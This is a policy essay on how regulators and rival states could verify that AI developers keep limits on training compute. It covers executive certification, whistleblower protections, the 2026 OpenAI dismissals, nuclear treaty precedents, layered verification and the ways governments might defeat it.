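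The first big prosecution over certification showed its weakness. Prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, with certifying false accounts in a $2.7 billion fraud. A jury acquitted him on every count in 2005, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. One of them, Weston Smith, had gone to prosecutors the year after he signed a false certification himself. Certification may therefore be most useful for the pressure it puts on people below the chief executive.

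Almost all the cost of a signed certification comes from the checks that give the signer good grounds to sign. A 2009 Securities and Exchange Commission study put the average yearly cost of assessing and auditing internal controls at $2.3 million, down from $2.9 million before the agency relaxed its rules. The lower figure would be about 0.1% of the value of a year of chip time in the running case.

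In the running example, the certificate might state that no run passed 10^26 FLOP without an outside safety test, that the compute account covers every chip the company owned, rented or borrowed, and that the signer has told the auditor about every unexplained gap. The head of infrastructure and the head of research should sign for their own areas before the chief executive signs for the whole company. If any of them refuses to sign, resigns or asks to change the wording, the company should have to tell the regulator.

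Current AI laws punish false statements much less severely. In California, a large developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its own safety framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.7% of the price of one run at the limit. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an executive who never asked how large the runs were has some protection. A certificate should remove that defence by requiring the signer to ask about the size of the runs before signing.

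The EU can impose larger fines. If a developer of general-purpose models gives the European Commission false or misleading information in answer to a formal request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At $30 billion in revenue (an assumed figure), 3% would be $900 million. All of these penalties fall on the company. In the United States, however, an individual who knowingly lies to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years, which is a strong reason to address the certificate to such an agency.

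### Why staff reports matter most when leaders lie

If the people who break the promise also control the job database, the board papers and the certificates, they can make all of these records agree. Outside receipts would then prove only that nobody had changed the false records since they were made. Someone who saw the run can contradict all of them.

A regulator can also learn from an insider's report where to look. If all the training missing from a transcript falls in one gap between two checkpoints, random checks will probably miss it. If an engineer named those two checkpoints, the regulator would need only one check.

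Employees have helped expose corporate fraud. At WorldCom, the internal audit team under Cynthia Cooper uncovered $3.8 billion of false entries in 2002, despite managers' attempts to delay its work. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees brought 17% of them to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. But most of the employees the researchers could identify said they had suffered for it, for instance by losing their jobs. Employees revealed a much larger share of frauds in health care, where they can often claim part of the money the government recovers.

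The chance that somebody speaks depends on how many people know. If k people know about a run, and each independently reports it with probability p in any year, the chance of at least one report in t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(k × t)

With 50 people, two years and an invented p of 2%, this is 87%. With 10 people, it is 33%. If fear of dismissal cuts p to 1%, the two figures fall to 63% and 18%. People don't really decide independently, since colleagues have the same loyalties and stock options. Volkswagen's deception lasted years, although New York's attorney general later alleged that dozens of employees knew of it. AI may also reduce the number of witnesses, because agents can now launch and supervise jobs that once needed a team of engineers.

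### What protects them now

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a violation of the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that these laws didn't help the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who published an open letter in June 2024, because the risks they feared weren't illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In the running case, breaking a voluntary promise might not violate any law either, so the agreement would have to protect anyone who reported the breach.

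California's SB 53 goes further than most laws by barring developers from punishing staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and by requiring large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. However, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably leaves out the infrastructure engineers who keep a training run going, and they may be the best witnesses to its size. The EU's protections are broader. Since August 2026 they have covered people who report breaches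 of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff.

Even under good laws, it is hard to establish why an employer dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders have almost no way to tell who is right.

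One remedy is to make talking to inspectors routine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report on verification suggests whistleblower programmes and says that prearranged interviews with insiders may also help. If the regulator privately interviewed 40 randomly chosen employees every year, managers couldn't easily work out which one had mentioned the run. Random selection would also reach people who would never volunteer a report but wouldn't lie if asked.

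### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 raised the question of what staff may tell an outside evaluator. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes. When the news broke on 1 October, an OpenAI spokesperson said an internal investigation had found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

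The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied a week later in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say that Korbak followed the company's policies as they stood, while the company was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by human monitors. The letter says that senior leaders knew of this work and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

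The accounts conflict most directly over METR. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni believes the researchers were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

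The public evidence can't settle this. OpenAI has published no specific charge, and the researchers have an interest in defending their own account. A company also has to be able to dismiss anyone who mishandles its secrets. One of the researchers' fears did not come true, since OpenAI announced a pilot with METR the following month. But staff who saw three colleagues leave without a public explanation may reasonably conclude that talking to evaluators is risky, even if OpenAI's reasons were good.

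Better records would have made the dispute easier to resolve. Before each evaluation begins, a developer should write down what its staff may tell the evaluator, and it should keep a log of what they share and who approved it. If it dismisses an employee who served as an evaluator's contact, it should give its reasons in writing to the employee, the evaluator and an independent board committee. The committee could check those reasons against the log without publishing secrets.

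### A run approved outside the minutes

Suppose that in February 2027 the developer's chief executive, head of research and head of infrastructure agree over dinner to let a run on 50,000 chips go past the limit without a safety test. Nobody writes anything down. The run lasts from 1 March to 9 May, and the papers for the next board meeting give its size as 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The observer at that meeting would see nothing wrong, but their copy of the papers would still be useful in 2029 because it records what the managers told the board. If other evidence established the true size, the regulator could use it with the copy to show that the managers had deceived the directors. The regulator could not show this from a log entry alone, because the entry might be a clerk's mistake.

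In January 2028 all three would have to sign certificates. The head of infrastructure may have been willing to keep quiet about a dinner but not to sign a false statement to a federal agency. If all three sign, each has a separate lawyer and a reason to be the first to cooperate with the regulator.

The staff who kept the run going are the most likely source of a report. At the fault rate Meta reported for Llama 3, 50,000 chips would have about 15 faults a day, or roughly 1,000 over the run. Engineers who dealt with the faults in early May would know that the run had not ended on 22 April, even if they had never heard of the limit. They might not think they had anything to report until an interviewer asked what they were working on that week.

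The regulator shouldn't treat one engineer's memory as proof, because people misremember and a few have grudges. It could compare the account with the repair tickets, the rack meters and the supplier's records of replacement parts. If the three leaders had used AI agents to run and repair the job with almost no staff, the regulator might have no one to interview and have to rely on that evidence alone.

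## What a rival state would need before it believed the evidence

The regulator in the running case can subpoena documents, search offices and prosecute people who lie to it. A rival state can do none of this in the developer's country, and it has to consider that the developer's government may have helped the developer cheat. Suppose the promise about runs over 10^26 FLOP becomes part of a treaty between the United States and China, and in 2029 China asks for proof that an American developer kept it.

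Records that satisfied the regulator could leave China unconvinced. If the witnesses who received the log's roots were an American university and an American auditor, the US government could have ordered them to accept backdated ones. It could also have obtained signing keys from an American chipmaker, or classified a run so that embedded evaluators couldn't discuss it. The random numbers used to choose which minutes of training to keep might have come from a US agency. China could doubt the records without evidence that any of this happened, because it couldn't rule it out. The United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese developer.

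These doubts already affect policy. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying he didn't know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause too. Developers' reports to their own governments can't settle such doubts, and the United Nations paper on verification notes that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks.

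If China found a forbidden run, it would also have to work out whether the company or the government was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory. A government should normally discover these before a foreign Verifier does, so it would look complicit if it failed to report one.

### Inspection and spying

Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which a state believes the openness needed to prove its compliance would make it less safe. This fear has some basis, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying.

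AI makes the problem worse because a model is much easier to copy than a weapon such as a missile. An inspector who leaves with two terabytes of weights has the model. The same data centre may also be used by an army or an intelligence agency. Harack and colleagues assume that future treaties might have to cover even these secret uses, and look for methods that would still work.

Baker and colleagues distinguish between declaring which clusters a developer owns and declaring what it runs on them. The first is less sensitive because a list of buildings doesn't help a competitor train a model, although an enemy could use it to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Under a first agreement, developers could therefore declare their clusters openly and keep everything about models and code inside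 a protected system.

### Missile factories and warheads

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how much access rivals can accept. It banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. But a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, still made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage was very similar to the SS-20's, so an SS-20 could have left the factory disguised as an SS-25.

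The treaty allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live at Votkinsk and watch the factory gate day and night for 13 years. They could measure any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, X-ray part of the missile inside its container, and look inside eight containers a year. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a rocket plant in Magna, Utah. Neither side let the other watch its production lines. In one dispute, in March 1990, several missiles left Votkinsk without an X-ray because the two sides disagreed over how the machine should operate, but the monitoring continued until 2001.

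Inspectors at one factory's gate can't see what happens elsewhere. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The missile's developer was not the manufacturer that inspectors had monitored, and American intelligence agencies, not inspectors, had detected it. Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

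Warheads are harder to inspect than missiles because a detailed measurement could reveal their design. In 2009 Russian scientists, working with American colleagues, demonstrated a device that measured the plutonium in a closed container. Its electronics hid the readings from the inspector and showed only red or green lights. Both sides had to trust those electronics, and a rival's AI chips pose the same problem.

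*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to check a warhead without recording its secret design. Suppose neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would add 300, 500 and 200 counts to three detectors. Before the test, the warhead's owner secretly loads those detectors with 700, 500 and 800 counts. A genuine warhead brings all three to 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about its shape, while a fake with a different shape gives uneven totals. The owner could try to load the detectors to suit a fake, so the inspector chooses at random which set of detectors to use on the warhead being tested and which to use on one already known to be genuine. Researchers later used this method to distinguish different arrangements of metal cubes, but no treaty has yet relied on it to authenticate warheads.

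*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that nuclear agreements overcame. States would need affordable, secure ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up an incomplete system early, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly once leaders wanted to. In one respect, AI inspectors would have a harder job than the American inspectors at Votkinsk, who could recognize a banned missile by its size, because a permitted training run looks much like a forbidden one from outside.

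### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways, or "layers", of checking large-scale AI. If states fully built any one layer, it could in principle verify compliance on its own, and the others would provide backup. The last column of the table below gives one way a government might defeat each layer.

| Layer | What it does | How a government might defeat it |
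|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Makes chips record and sign what they run | Get the keys from the chipmaker |
| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Use a building that has no taps |
| Analog sensors | Compare power use and repeated work with the declaration | Tamper with the computers that analyse the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations confidentially | Prosecute staff for revealing state secrets |
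| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Choose loyal staff and rehearse them |
| National intelligence | Uses spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Keep the project small and off ordinary networks |

Several unreliable layers of checks can together catch most violations if the layers fail independently. As a hypothetical example, if each of the six layers missed half of all violations, and did so independently, all six would miss a given violation only 1.6% of the time (0.5^6).

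Now suppose there is a chance c that the cheating government has found one weakness that defeats k of the layers at once. If each working layer still misses with probability m, the chance that all six miss is

c × m^(6−k) + (1 − c) × m^6

| Layers that the weakness defeats | Chance of missing the violation if c = 20% | Chance if the weakness certainly exists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.6% |
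| 2 | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 11% | 50% |

Taps and sensors could easily fail together, because both may depend on the same trusted computers to analyse their data, but losing two layers is tolerable. A secret site is much more serious. If a government filled one with chips that were in no inventory, none of the three hardware layers would cover them. If it also staffed the site with a few dozen people it had vetted, whistleblowing and interviews would achieve little, so only foreign intelligence would be left.

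The claim that imperfect layers make cheating hard is therefore convincing for a company that cheats in its own data centres against its government's wishes, but much weaker for a government that cheats at a secret site. Baker and colleagues warn that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest part. If it would catch 98% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, a sensible cheat would build a hidden one. A cheat could also combine a small hidden site with a little undeclared work at a known one. They suggest allowing for this by setting the threshold for each check below the overall limit, perhaps at half that limit.

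More verification layers also produce more false alarms. If each layer has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, six layers have a 26% chance of at least one. A false accusation between nuclear powers is dangerous. Baker and colleagues propose responses that escalate from asking for an explanation, to conducting a focused investigation, to demanding a temporary halt at particular clusters.

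States couldn't use all six layers today. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. If each of these three missed half of all violations and their failures were independent, together they would miss 12.5%.

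### Undeclared sites

A treaty would cover every developer in the country, so the accounting would have to be much more accurate than in the running case. Suppose the United States has 10 million chips like the developer's. In two years they could perform 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP. To rule out one hidden run of 10^26 FLOP by accounting for all this compute, China would need an account accurate to 0.04%. The AI Futures Project thinks a single company could get its error down to about 6%. Even a national account with a 1% error could rule out only runs above 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 25 times the limit.

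*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that states may be much more likely to agree to rules they can reliably verify. Baker and colleagues aim to detect activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, but say it may be more practical to start at hundreds of thousands. The United States and China might therefore have to choose a higher limit than a domestic regulator would. Baker and colleagues also expect violations to become easier every year as chips and algorithms improve. They think verification can't hold back a given level of ability indefinitely, but can let states understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

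*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten ways of finding forbidden training and data centres by how much access they need. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, some need its permission, and some need rules about advanced hardware. Satellite images, which need no permission, would easily reveal the 110-megawatt site in the running case. A site with 4,000 chips would be harder to spot, because at 1,100 watts each the chips draw only 4.4 megawatts, and their 56 racks would fit in an ordinary industrial building. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will soon be able to spread a large training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

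Counting chips as they leave the factory would be the closest equivalent to the gate at Votkinsk. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, but the chips are much smaller than missiles. About 60 of the largest fit on one silicon wafer, and factories move wafers in boxes of 25, so three boxes could hold enough chips for a forbidden run. Inspectors would probably do better to work at the plants that join the chips to their memory, or to compare the number of wafers that enter a factory with the number of chips that come out.

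Such a count would have to cover both countries' factories. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy and was trying to build its own. The Commerce Department had just tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. These controls may slow China down, but they also mean that American sales records will cover less of its computing.

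### A data centre that both sides trust

To check work at declared sites, Harack and colleagues propose that the countries install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centres. They also propose a separate data centre, inspected by both countries, where each can run checks on the other's secrets.

Hardware that does only one job is easier for a rival to examine. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, so nobody could rule out a hidden feature. A device that only hashes data and signs the result could be far simpler, and might use older parts that both countries know how to make. The packet-hashing device that Cankaya and colleagues designed is based on a similar idea.

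In the running case, the American developer would bring the files that its devices had committed to in 2027 and 2028. A program whose code both countries had read would repeat the chosen segments of training and report only whether each one matched. Its answers for 300 segments would total 300 bits, compared with 16 trillion bits in a two-terabyte model. Even 300 bits could reveal a few valuable training settings, so American experts would still need to make sure that the program couldn't encode anything else in its answers.

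The United States and China might not trust each other's chips even inside the centre. They could repeat every segment of the computation on both American and Chinese chips, so that a false result would go unnoticed only if both had the same flaw, although getting different chips to agree exactly is hard. Repeating the work wouldn't stop a chip from leaking what it processed, so the building would also need shielding, guards from both countries, and a rule that no storage device leaves intact, and it couldn't be connected to any outside network. Harack and colleagues also discuss putting the centre on neutral ground, which might reassure China more than a site in Nevada would.

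Harack and colleagues think states can't verify rules about computing in data centres today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They think a scheme like theirs could be working "within a few years". A modest version of the shared centre might not cost much. A thousand chips could repeat the 300 one-minute segments in three weeks, and would cost $30 million at the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier. Even if the building, shielding and guards tripled that, the total would be 3% of the cost of the developer's own chips. Checking every developer in two countries would cost much more.

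Inspectors living on site could replace some of the technology. They could count chips, check seals, watch repairs and confirm that no unrecorded cable leaves the building. Baker and colleagues note that chips whose security features reveal tampering, but don't prevent it, would need random inspections anyway. If each chip had a strong seal and inspectors could arrive at any time, states might not have to wait for tamper-proof cases. Inspectors could also confirm that a cluster was switched off, which would be enough for a complete pause. But they can't see what a running chip is computing, so they can't replace commitments and repeated work. Thirty inspectors, the number at Votkinsk, would cost $15 million a year at $500,000 each, less than 1% of the value of a year of the cluster's time.

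### American and Chinese research

On 24 November 2026, twelve scholars from China, the United States and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two countries might verify AI commitments. It explains how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims and describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Evaluators and interviews would most naturally belong to the first, cryptographic proofs to the second, and taps and shared data centres to the third.

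Shih and colleagues draw lessons from past cooperation and are cautious about how soon any of this could work. They say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and industry. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools together in a way both would trust. The paper doesn't bind either government, but a shared vocabulary is useful because negotiators need to agree on what a claim is before they can agree to check it.

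The United States and China have worked together on verification before. In the 1980s they ran secret listening posts in western China that tracked Soviet missile tests, which helped the United States monitor Soviet compliance with arms agreements. In the 1990s American and Chinese nuclear laboratories developed ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and demonstrated a system in Beijing in 1998. That programme ended soon afterwards, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Similar accusations could end joint work on AI verification, so it should start with tools that contain no secrets.

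### Official talks

The two governments now have a formal dialogue on AI, but it does not cover verification. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference is that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

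After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account describes a way to check compliance. The military promise would also be among the hardest to verify, since Harack and colleagues think that states could check rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent even after five years of work.

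Institutions are a further obstacle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* finds that at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies have a stake in the subject, but that Beijing has no body clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of advanced models. The roadmap expects the process to take at least one or two years and to produce a mix of technical channels and political oversight instead of a single treaty.

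One or both governments may also not want to be checked. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, considers a treaty under which each country would declare large training runs in advance. Both might want the warning if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if the burden of responding to a surprise outweighed the benefit of secrecy. But if one of them thought a large enough lead would be decisive, its wish to win would give it a strong reason to hide its runs, even if better verification reduced its fear that the other side was cheating.

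Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for talking anyway, because seeing more of each other's safety practices could reduce some of the pressure on both countries to race. That visibility is achievable without a treaty, and some of it doesn't depend on governments.

### What a developer can do without its government

A developer can publish the designs of its taps, meters and logging software, and invite foreign experts to try to defeat them. Baker and colleagues list company pilots, adversarial testing and open designs for security hardware among the work the field needs most. In the United States, the developer should publish the designs before inviting the experts, because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can legally count as exporting it, while published information is generally exempt. It could then make a hundred identical devices, let the experts choose ten to take apart,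 and install some of the rest. The experts would still need a way to confirm later that nobody had swapped the installed devices.

The developer could publicly post the daily roots of its training log at almost no cost. A Chinese university could save them, giving China dates that no American institution could alter. The developer could also generate the random numbers that select training segments by combining committed numbers from several countries, so that one honest source would be enough to keep the result unpredictable.

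Construction choices are harder to reverse. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as good practice. If a developer puts military customers' work in a separate building, its government can more easily admit foreign inspectors to the other buildings. The developer can also leave space for taps and sealed equipment, as it would for a domestic regulator, but it shouldn't expect China to accept a sealed device that only American engineers have examined.

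Nothing the developer publishes can show that its government isn't training a model somewhere else. Finding undeclared sites takes intelligence agencies, chip counts at factories and a right to inspect suspicious buildings, which only governments can provide. Only governments can admit foreign inspectors on equal terms, or promise not to prosecute an engineer who tells those inspectors about a secret training run. A treaty would also need a rule for what happens when a government refuses an inspection. Nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, and without a similar rule for AI, a government could hide a violation by refusing inspections.
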